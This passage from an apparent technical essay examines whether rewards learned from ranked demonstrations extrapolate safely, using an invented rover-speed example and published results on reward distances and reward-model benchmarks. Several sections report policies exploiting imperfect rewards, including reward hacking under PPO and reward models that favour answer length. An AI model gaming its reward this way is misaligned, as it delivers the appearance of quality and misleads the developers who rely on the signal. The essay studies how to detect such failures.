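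Here J is the discounted return under the true reward and γ is the discount factor. The policy term ε_Φ is the largest difference in any single discounted feature count between the optimal policy and the learned one.

The right-hand side bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the optimal one. The difference in feature counts contributes at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. The learned reward can also be too high by up to max|ε| at every step of the learned policy, and too low by as much at every step of the optimal policy. With discounting, these errors add up to at most 2 · max|ε| / (1 − γ). If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than the total bound, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

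With a discount factor of 0.9 and a worst error of 0.1, the second term is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the demonstrator must fall short by more than 2 plus the policy term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, and 2 is a fifth of that range. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the term to 20 and the largest return to 100, so the term is still a fifth of the range.

The maximum in max|ε| covers all states, including those that no demonstration reached. Suppose the rover learns the reward v/8, and the true reward is v/8 up to 3 m/s and zero above it. The error is zero at the three demonstrated speeds, so a designer who measured it only there would conclude that both terms are zero. But at 8 m/s the error is 1, which makes the second term 20, twice the largest possible return. The theorem then gives no guarantee, and none would be justified, because the rover drives at 8 m/s and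 earns nothing. To apply the theorem, the designer must already know that the learned reward is nearly right beyond the frontier, which is what an extrapolation needs to establish.

The reward error is a more serious obstacle than the policy term, ε_Φ. The policy term can be large even when little return is at stake, because two almost identical rewards can have optimal policies with very different feature counts, as when a tiny brightness weight changes sign. The term is also unnecessary if the search finds the best policy for the learned reward. Under the learned reward, that policy scores at least as high as the truly optimal one, so its true shortfall is at most 2 · max|ε| / (1 − γ).

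The theorem also guarantees only a better return than the average demonstration, not the best one. Imitation alone can sometimes achieve this. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the clone beat the average demonstration in Pong and GAIL beat it in Beam Rider, although neither matched the best demonstration. The same proof works if the best demonstration's return replaces the average on the left side of the condition, but this makes the left side smaller and the condition harder to meet.

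### Why a small average error is not enough

A designer can't measure the largest error over all states, but can estimate the average error on recorded ones. A low average is weak evidence, because optimisation changes which states the policy visits. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand was at 8 m/s, and the learned reward is wrong by 1 there and exact everywhere else. The average error is 0.001, but a policy that always drives at 8 m/s gets a reward that is wrong by 1 at every step. A guarantee based on the average has to multiply it by how many times more often a state occurs under the new policy than in the data, which is 1,000 here. If the new policy visits a state that the data never include, no finite multiplier is enough, so the average can't bound the error.

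*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) finds that optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers the true return, in a wide range of environments. The paper proposes a rule for stopping before that point and proves bounds on the loss. Stopping early is a reasonable precaution, but any such guarantee requires a limit on how much the true reward can differ from the one being optimised. If the true reward may drop to zero just above 3 m/s, the speed of the best demonstration, then the critical point is at that speed.

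### Known structure

Sometimes a designer knows something about the reward that holds everywhere. For example, Syed and Schapire's guarantee of improvement requires knowing only the signs of the feature weights in a linear reward. Knowing how smooth the reward is can also justify going a limited distance past the frontier.

Suppose the operator's answers put the gap between 2 and 3 m/s at 0.375, as under B. Suppose also that an engineer knows from the physics of wear that each extra metre per second gains at most 0.25 less than the one before. Going from 3 to 4 m/s then gains at least 0.125, and going from 4 to 5 loses at most 0.125, so 4 is certain to be better than 3, and 5 is certain to be no worse than 3. But the reward at 8 m/s could be 1.875 lower than at 3, so the engineer's knowledge justifies a small increase in speed but not a large one. A plain ranking wouldn't justify even the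 small increase, because it doesn't give the size of the gap between 2 and 3.

Kim and colleagues use another kind of known structure, a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the maximum reward. Suppose that A, B and C are each scaled to a maximum of 1, that B is the true reward, and that each run's limit is its shortfall under B. The limit for the run at 3 m/s is then 0.0625, which rules out A because that run falls short by 0.625 under A. The limit for the run at 1 m/s is 0.5625, which rules out C because that run falls short by 0.667 under C, so only B is left.

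Kim and colleagues prove that such limits can recover the right rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and the limits are close to the actual shortfalls. These conditions are demanding. In the rover example, if A is the true reward, the three runs fall short by 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625, and limits set at those values do not rule out B. Ruling it out requires a demonstration at speeds above 6 m/s.

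The best objection to this approach, which also applies to feature signs, is that the knowledge has to hold for behaviour that nobody has ranked. An engineer who knows about wear may not know that the rover tips over at 5 m/s. Similarly, a person can't say how far a run falls short of the optimum without some idea of the optimum's value. Known structure is therefore more convincing when it comes from a separate source, such as physics or earlier engineering tests, than when the designer infers it from the same demonstrations.

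### A model of how the learner improves

When the runs come from a learner, the changes between them contain more evidence about the reward than their order does. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that, at each improvement, the learner estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action under its current policy π₁, then adopts a new policy π₂ that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). α controls how random the policy stays.

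Inverting this rule gives a reward:

r(s, a) = α · ln π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at the next state ]

where E is the average over possible next states and KL is the divergence between the two policies there. Jacq and colleagues prove that this equals the true reward up to shaping, so it has the same optimal policy. One improvement is enough if the observer knows both policies, α, γ and the dynamics of the environment exactly.

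Suppose the rover's learner picks one of the eight speeds for each run, starts by choosing at random, and then updates its policy once with α = 1. Under A, the new policy picks 8 m/s about 148 times as often as 3 m/s. Under B, it picks 3 m/s about 6.5 times as often as 8 m/s, and under C it picks the two equally often. The three rewards therefore produce different policies after one update, even though no ranking of runs at 1, 2 and 3 m/s could tell them apart.

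In a small grid world, the learner's random policy scored −19.7 and its first improvement scored 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. Jacq and colleagues then made the test harder by limiting the observer to 1,000 state-action pairs per update, giving it the wrong value of α, and having it assume the same update rule for learners that followed different ones.

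| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement (the assumed rule) | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

They also tested simulated robots trained with PPO, setting the first observed policy's score to 0 and the last one's to 1. The observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect that Hopper's frequent falls early in training looked rewarding to the observer. Overall, the method tolerates a wrong update rule surprisingly well, but not always.

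*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* assumes instead that the learner changes its policy parameters θ in the direction that raises its expected return fastest:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (∇ψ) w

Here α is the learning rate, w contains the weights of a linear reward, and ∇ψ describes how each feature count responds to each parameter. The observer finds w by least squares, and the solution is unique if no feature's effect on the updates is a combination of the other features' effects. The learner doesn't have to improve at every step, so the method suits human learners, who often get worse before they get better.

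In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, this method recovered the reward weights from learners using four algorithms, including some that don't follow a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four. The gradient method also found a good reward for Hopper, where theirs had failed, but it only had to weigh two hand-picked features there, the distance moved and the squared size of the action. Theirs had to train a whole network, so the comparison reflects the features as much as the update rules.

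An observer can sometimes even use step sizes to work out where a reward peaks. Suppose a learner's average speed goes from 1 to 1.75 and then to 2.3125 m/s. If the learning rate was constant at 1, the slope of the reward was 0.75 at the first speed and 0.5625 at the second. These slopes match B, and if the features are v and v², the peak is at 4 m/s. But if the learning rate fell from 0.75 to 0.5625, the same speeds fit A, and the best speed is 8 m/s. The observer therefore needs to know the learning rate, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) still assumes this knowledge, along with the form of the update. The gradient paper estimates the learning rates together with the weights, which can't work in this example because both explanations fit perfectly.

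The most serious objection extends Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from planners to update rules, which have the same role. If the rule is unrestricted, any reward can explain any sequence of policies. An observer can look up the rule for a program such as PPO, but not for a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that even their Boltzmann learner is an unrealistic model of people, because it would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

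A learner's choices also provide little information about actions it has hardly tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' error bound includes a factor of 1/κ, where κ is at most the observed frequency of the rarest action. If the learner drives at 8 m/s in one run out of a thousand, this factor makes the bound at least a thousand times looser. In the rover calculation, the update was informative about 8 m/s because the learner's estimate for that speed was correct. A real learner would normally need to have driven that fast to get a correct estimate.

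### Human concepts

Goodman's own solution to his riddle was *entrenchment*. People should keep projecting "green" rather than "grue" because they have long made successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Pretraining a network on human writing and photographs may give it a similar bias. Its features reflect distinctions that people notice and name, so speed should be easier to extract from them than g. A reward that is a simple function of such features is more likely to extrapolate the way the operator's own judgement would.

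People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, even though no-free-lunch results apply to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that don't come from observation. A model trained on enough human judgements might pick up some of these assumptions.

But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

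A more basic objection is that human concepts exclude too little. Speed and brightness are both ordinary concepts, so relying on such concepts rules out g but not the headlight reward. It also doesn't decide between A, B and C, which correspond to the ordinary ideas "the faster the better", "not too fast" and "fast enough". People also notice answer length and bold type, and reward models for language models have learned to favour both. Human concepts are therefore a good reason to ignore grue-like rewards, which hardly anyone would propose, but a poor reason for choosing among the rewards that people do propose.

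### A record of success

A designer might also trust a method because it has worked before. On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. If tasks were drawn at random from the same population, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would give an 80 per cent chance of success on the next one.

The objection is that the estimate depends on which tasks count as similar. When Shah and colleagues reran T-REX's network version, it beat the best demonstration in one task out of five, which gives an estimate of 29 per cent by the same rule. Even the same robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, gave different results in the two sets of experiments, and nobody would have known in advance that the changes in set-up mattered so much. Goodman's riddle applies here, because past tasks resemble a new one in some respects and differ in others,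 and we can't tell from the record alone which respects matter.

The published results also come from tasks with a known true reward. Many of these tasks are games and simulated robots in which doing more of the same thing earns more reward. People who learn a reward from rankings because they can't write one down may well have a different kind of task.

A learned reward that worked for one policy may fail for the next, even on the same task. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues instead reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points, and studied where this fails in both small tabular tasks and continuous control. One likely reason for these failures is that the first agent's behaviour shaped the comparisons, so the reward was corrected along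 the path that agent took. A new agent can reach states where the reward was never corrected. A reward's past success is therefore most useful as evidence when the new policy will start from the same place, train in the same way and visit much the same states. A policy that goes far beyond the best demonstration is unlikely to stay within those states.

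## How can an extrapolation be tested before it is used?

A designer can run a small test of the extrapolation on the new task itself, since a method's results on other tasks are weak evidence about a new one. With twelve ranked runs, for example, the designer can hold out the best few, train on the rest, and check whether the learned reward puts the held-out runs in the right order.

### Hiding the best runs

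The *withheld-frontier test* has three rounds. The designer trains on the lowest six runs and predicts the order of the top six, then repeats this with the lowest eight and top four, and finally with the lowest ten and top two. The score is pairwise accuracy, the share of withheld pairs in the right order. There are 15 pairs in the first round, 6 in the second and 1 in the third. The designer runs the test for every bias under consideration and for a trivial predictor that learns nothing, such as "the longer run is better". Brown and colleagues did something similar in their robot experiments when they trained on the worst runs and predicted the returns of much better ones.

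In this invented case, the operator's true reward is B (v − v²/8), which is hidden from the program. The lowest six runs get both longer and faster with rank, from 40 steps at 0.5 m/s to 94 steps at 1.5 m/s. The last two columns give the predictions of two methods trained on those six runs. One extrapolates in a straight line, like reward A, and the other levels off at the fastest speed in its training runs.

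| Run | Speed (m/s) | Steps | True return | Straight line | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6 | 100 | 128.0 | 160 | 150 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 90 | 135.0 | 180 | 135 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 110 | 147.3 | 187 | 165 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 95 | 159.6 | 228 | 142.5 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 115 | 172.5 | 230 | 172.5 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 105 | 196.9 | 315 | 157.5 |

The pairwise accuracies on the withheld runs, also invented, are:

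| Predictor | Trained on 6 | Trained on 8 | Trained on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15 of 15 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Levelling off | 10 of 15 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Run length | 10 of 15 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 |

In the first round, the levelling method does exactly as well as the trivial predictor, run length. All six withheld runs are faster than 1.5 m/s, so the method gives every step the same reward and always ranks longer runs higher. Without the comparison to run length, 67 per cent might have looked like modest evidence that the method had learned something about speed.

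The designer should also check that the withheld runs score above the training runs. The levelling method fails this check too, because it gives run 8 a return of 135 and the lower-ranked run 6 a return of 141.

A correct ordering is stronger evidence in some rounds than in others. Random guessing would put six runs in perfect order once in 720 attempts, but would order the single pair in the last round correctly half the time. The 22 results are also not independent, since they all come from the same six runs. If the designer tries thirty biases and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score will be due to luck.

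### What a pass leaves open

The straight-line method ranked all 22 pairs correctly, but it would still send the rover to 8 m/s, where B gives zero reward. The withheld runs only covered speeds from 1.6 to 3 m/s. B keeps rising until 4 m/s, so A and B rank those runs in the same order. Success on runs just beyond the data shows only that the trend continued that far. No split of these twelve runs could have revealed the peak, because none of them reached it.

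The test also uses runs that already exist, while a policy search looks for whichever run scores highest. The rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* ordered more than 92 per cent of new pairs correctly but still produced poor policies. Withholding the best runs is a harder test than withholding random ones, but the ranked runs may not contain the trick that an optimiser will find.

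A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. If a method can't predict the next step when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it with a longer one. (It may still do better with all twelve runs than it did with six, so a failure isn't conclusive.)

### Plotting predicted against true returns

When a true score exists, the designer can test the learned reward on runs much better than any in the ranking. An *extrapolation plot* has one point per run, with the true return on the horizontal axis and the learned return on the vertical. Brown and colleagues drew these plots for T-REX, with the demonstrations in one colour and unseen runs in another, and rescaled the learned returns to the range of the true ones. If the points keep rising past the best demonstration, the reward still ranks better runs higher. If they flatten or turn down, the plot shows roughly where the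 reward stops being useful.

By this measure, T-REX extrapolated accurately in five of the eight Atari games, and Q*bert was the only game with a poor plot but a high-scoring policy. The unseen runs in such a plot usually come from an agent trained on the true score, so they include good play but hardly any of the bad play that the learned reward might overrate.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turned the plot into a number, the Pearson distance

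D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of returns. It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. They also found a flaw in using it on returns. If runs start in different states, potential shaping can move the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1, although it doesn't change the best policy. In one simple task, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart.

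### Distances between rewards

Their remedy is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares rewards on single steps instead of whole runs. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping term added to R cancels in this expression. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. Because correlation ignores scale and constants, A and 2A are at distance 0.

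The rover shows why the coverage matters. For rewards that depend only on the state, EPIC reduces to the correlation between the two rewards over the states measured. Between A and B it gives:

| Speeds measured (m/s) | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.71 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.99 |

The rewards are nearly the same at the demonstrated speeds and nearly opposite from 4 m/s upwards. All three answers are correct. A small distance on the demonstrations means only that both rewards fit them.

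Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make the same point. In their task, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

| Reward | Distance, random policy's steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
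|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A designer who measured on either the random or the expert steps alone would have preferred Mirage, which produces a far worse policy. The mixture revealed the problem because its policy, which acted sometimes expertly and sometimes at random, got past the wall, strayed from the goal, and happened to reach the bad state.

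The guarantee that comes with EPIC has the same dependence. The true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and K says how much more often a step can occur under the optimal policies than in the coverage distribution. As with the bound based on average error, the guarantee disappears if an optimal policy takes a step that the coverage leaves out.

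*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to EPIC's broad coverage because its random samples evaluate a learned reward outside the reward's training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The objection is fair when the samples combine states that could never follow one another. But when the transitions are possible and merely unseen, a test of extrapolation should find those inaccurate values. Coverage remains a difficulty in recent work such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which deals with samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

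Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance removes shaping, and also any differences that average out over an action's chance outcomes. It then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

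U · (best true return − worst true return) · d

where d is the distance and U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound on the worst such loss, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. EPIC has no bound of this form, because its bound grows with the size of the reward instead of the range of achievable returns.

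Over 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to calculate in continuous environments. For the Reacher arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, but should have been 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards sensibly, so they may be more useful for comparing candidates than for showing that a single candidate is accurate. STARC also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a distance measured in one environment may not hold in another.

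Computing either distance requires the true reward. Without it, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between models trained in different ways, reasoning that a larger cluster is more likely to be right. That reasoning is doubtful for extrapolation, because models that share an error, like the five straight-line rover networks, also form a tight cluster.

### A weak teacher and a change of data

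Language models allow a different kind of test, in which the training and test data come from different sources. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied it to *weak-to-strong* reward modelling, where a small model labels comparisons and a larger one learns from the labels. The small model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each training set was halved: a weak teacher learned from the correct labels in one half and then labelled the other half for a strong student. The teacher and student were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, or Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. Each student then faced the test set of its own dataset and those of the two others in the same category, with no further training. These are the accuracies of the Llama models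 trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Strong student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| The same with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong model, correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On its own test set, the ordinary student beats its teacher, but on Anthropic Helpful it is barely better than chance. The paper's remedy, *anchoring*, penalizes the network for moving its internal representation of an answer away from that of the pretrained model. This strengthens the bias towards features the base model already had, and in this case it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Anchoring doesn't always help, though. A Qwen student trained with anchoring on the same dataset scored 2.6 points below its own teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

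Changing datasets lowered scores more than using weak labels did. Averaged over all the transfers, a strong model trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset scored 5.22 points below one trained on the right dataset. Learning from a weak teacher lowered the ordinary student's score by only another 1.15 points, and the anchored student's by 0.23. Le and colleagues note that the datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling rules, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. It is also an incomplete test for the question here, because the new datasets contain different answers but not necessarily better ones. The experiment includes no policy training either, although anchoring improved the choice among four candidate answers by 2.2 points.

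### Does benchmark accuracy predict the policy?

Developers of language models usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed benchmark. This accuracy is a better guide for some uses of the reward than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

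Malik and colleagues found that with PPO, a reward model's benchmark score mostly stopped predicting the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained policies on 17 reward models, and those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The policy was much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. These results use the best checkpoint of each training run, so they may hide some of the damage from training too long. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

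Picking among 16 answers keeps the reward model close to what the original language model writes, while PPO changes what the language model writes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three types of reward model did about equally well at picking answers, but two of them quickly degraded through reward hacking under PPO.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They tested a few rewards on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and correlated several properties with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data.

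| Property of the reward | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on benchmark-style answers | −0.507 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.283 |
| Variance across the policy's answers | 0.834 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.940 |

The negative signs are partly due to the design, which included a perfectly accurate reward with the gaps between rewards deliberately narrowed. They also apply only to early training. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward and may then fall. A wrong extrapolation does its harm at that later stage. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical example of narrowed gaps. A judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave almost the same reward to all four new answers in each group,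 and a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained the better policy.

Other recent results also suggest that a reward model can predict better without improving the final result. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models trained on another model's answers improved on their own validation data but did not improve performance on the final task. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), rewards that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to similar policies across 12 offline control tasks.

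Some measures predict policy quality better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested 17 reward models and found that accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in policy quality, while its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 per cent. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons. On one dataset, a score that requires both a correct verdict and sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality, while accuracy alone was a weak predictor. Each paper introduced the measure that performed better, so these figures may be lower when others use the measures. Checking the reasons is still an attractive idea, because a reward model that is right for the wrong reasons tends to fail beyond its data.

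### Which tests remain without a true score

How much of this a designer can use depends on who, if anyone, can recognise better behaviour.

| Test | A true score exists | People can judge it once they see it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the ranked runs |
| Extrapolation plot | Yes | With human ranks in place of scores | No |
| EPIC or STARC distance to the true reward | Yes | Only to a stand-in learned from many judgements | No |
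| Train a policy and examine it | Yes | Yes | Only for faults that people can see |
| Comparison with run length or a constant reward | Yes | Yes | Within the ranked runs |

Every test works in a video game with a score, but nobody needs a learned reward there. The tests can still help in choosing a method for another task, if that task is similar to the game.

In the middle column, the most valuable test is to train the policy and show people what it does. The operator may not be able to write down a reward for driving, but can watch the rover at 4 m/s and say whether that is better than 3 m/s. The operator can then add the new run to the ranking, as in the Breakout experiment with added runs, before anyone tries 5 m/s. Increasing the speed in small steps keeps each extrapolation short, and testing in a simulator limits the damage from bad ones.

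Inspection still can't reveal errors in how the reward ranks outcomes that the policy avoids. As in the earlier decision with three outcomes, such an error goes unnoticed until the best outcome is no longer available.

The last column covers behaviour whose value people can't judge even after seeing it. Suppose the operator cares about wear that only shows after ten years. People might still be able to rank the poor runs, where the damage is obvious, so the withheld-frontier test can eliminate methods that fail at that level. But nothing in the table can confirm the reward for the better runs. The remaining option is to rehearse on tasks where the answer is known, with a deliberately limited judge in place of the operator, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Even with correct labels, scores in those experiments fell by about five points when only the dataset changed.
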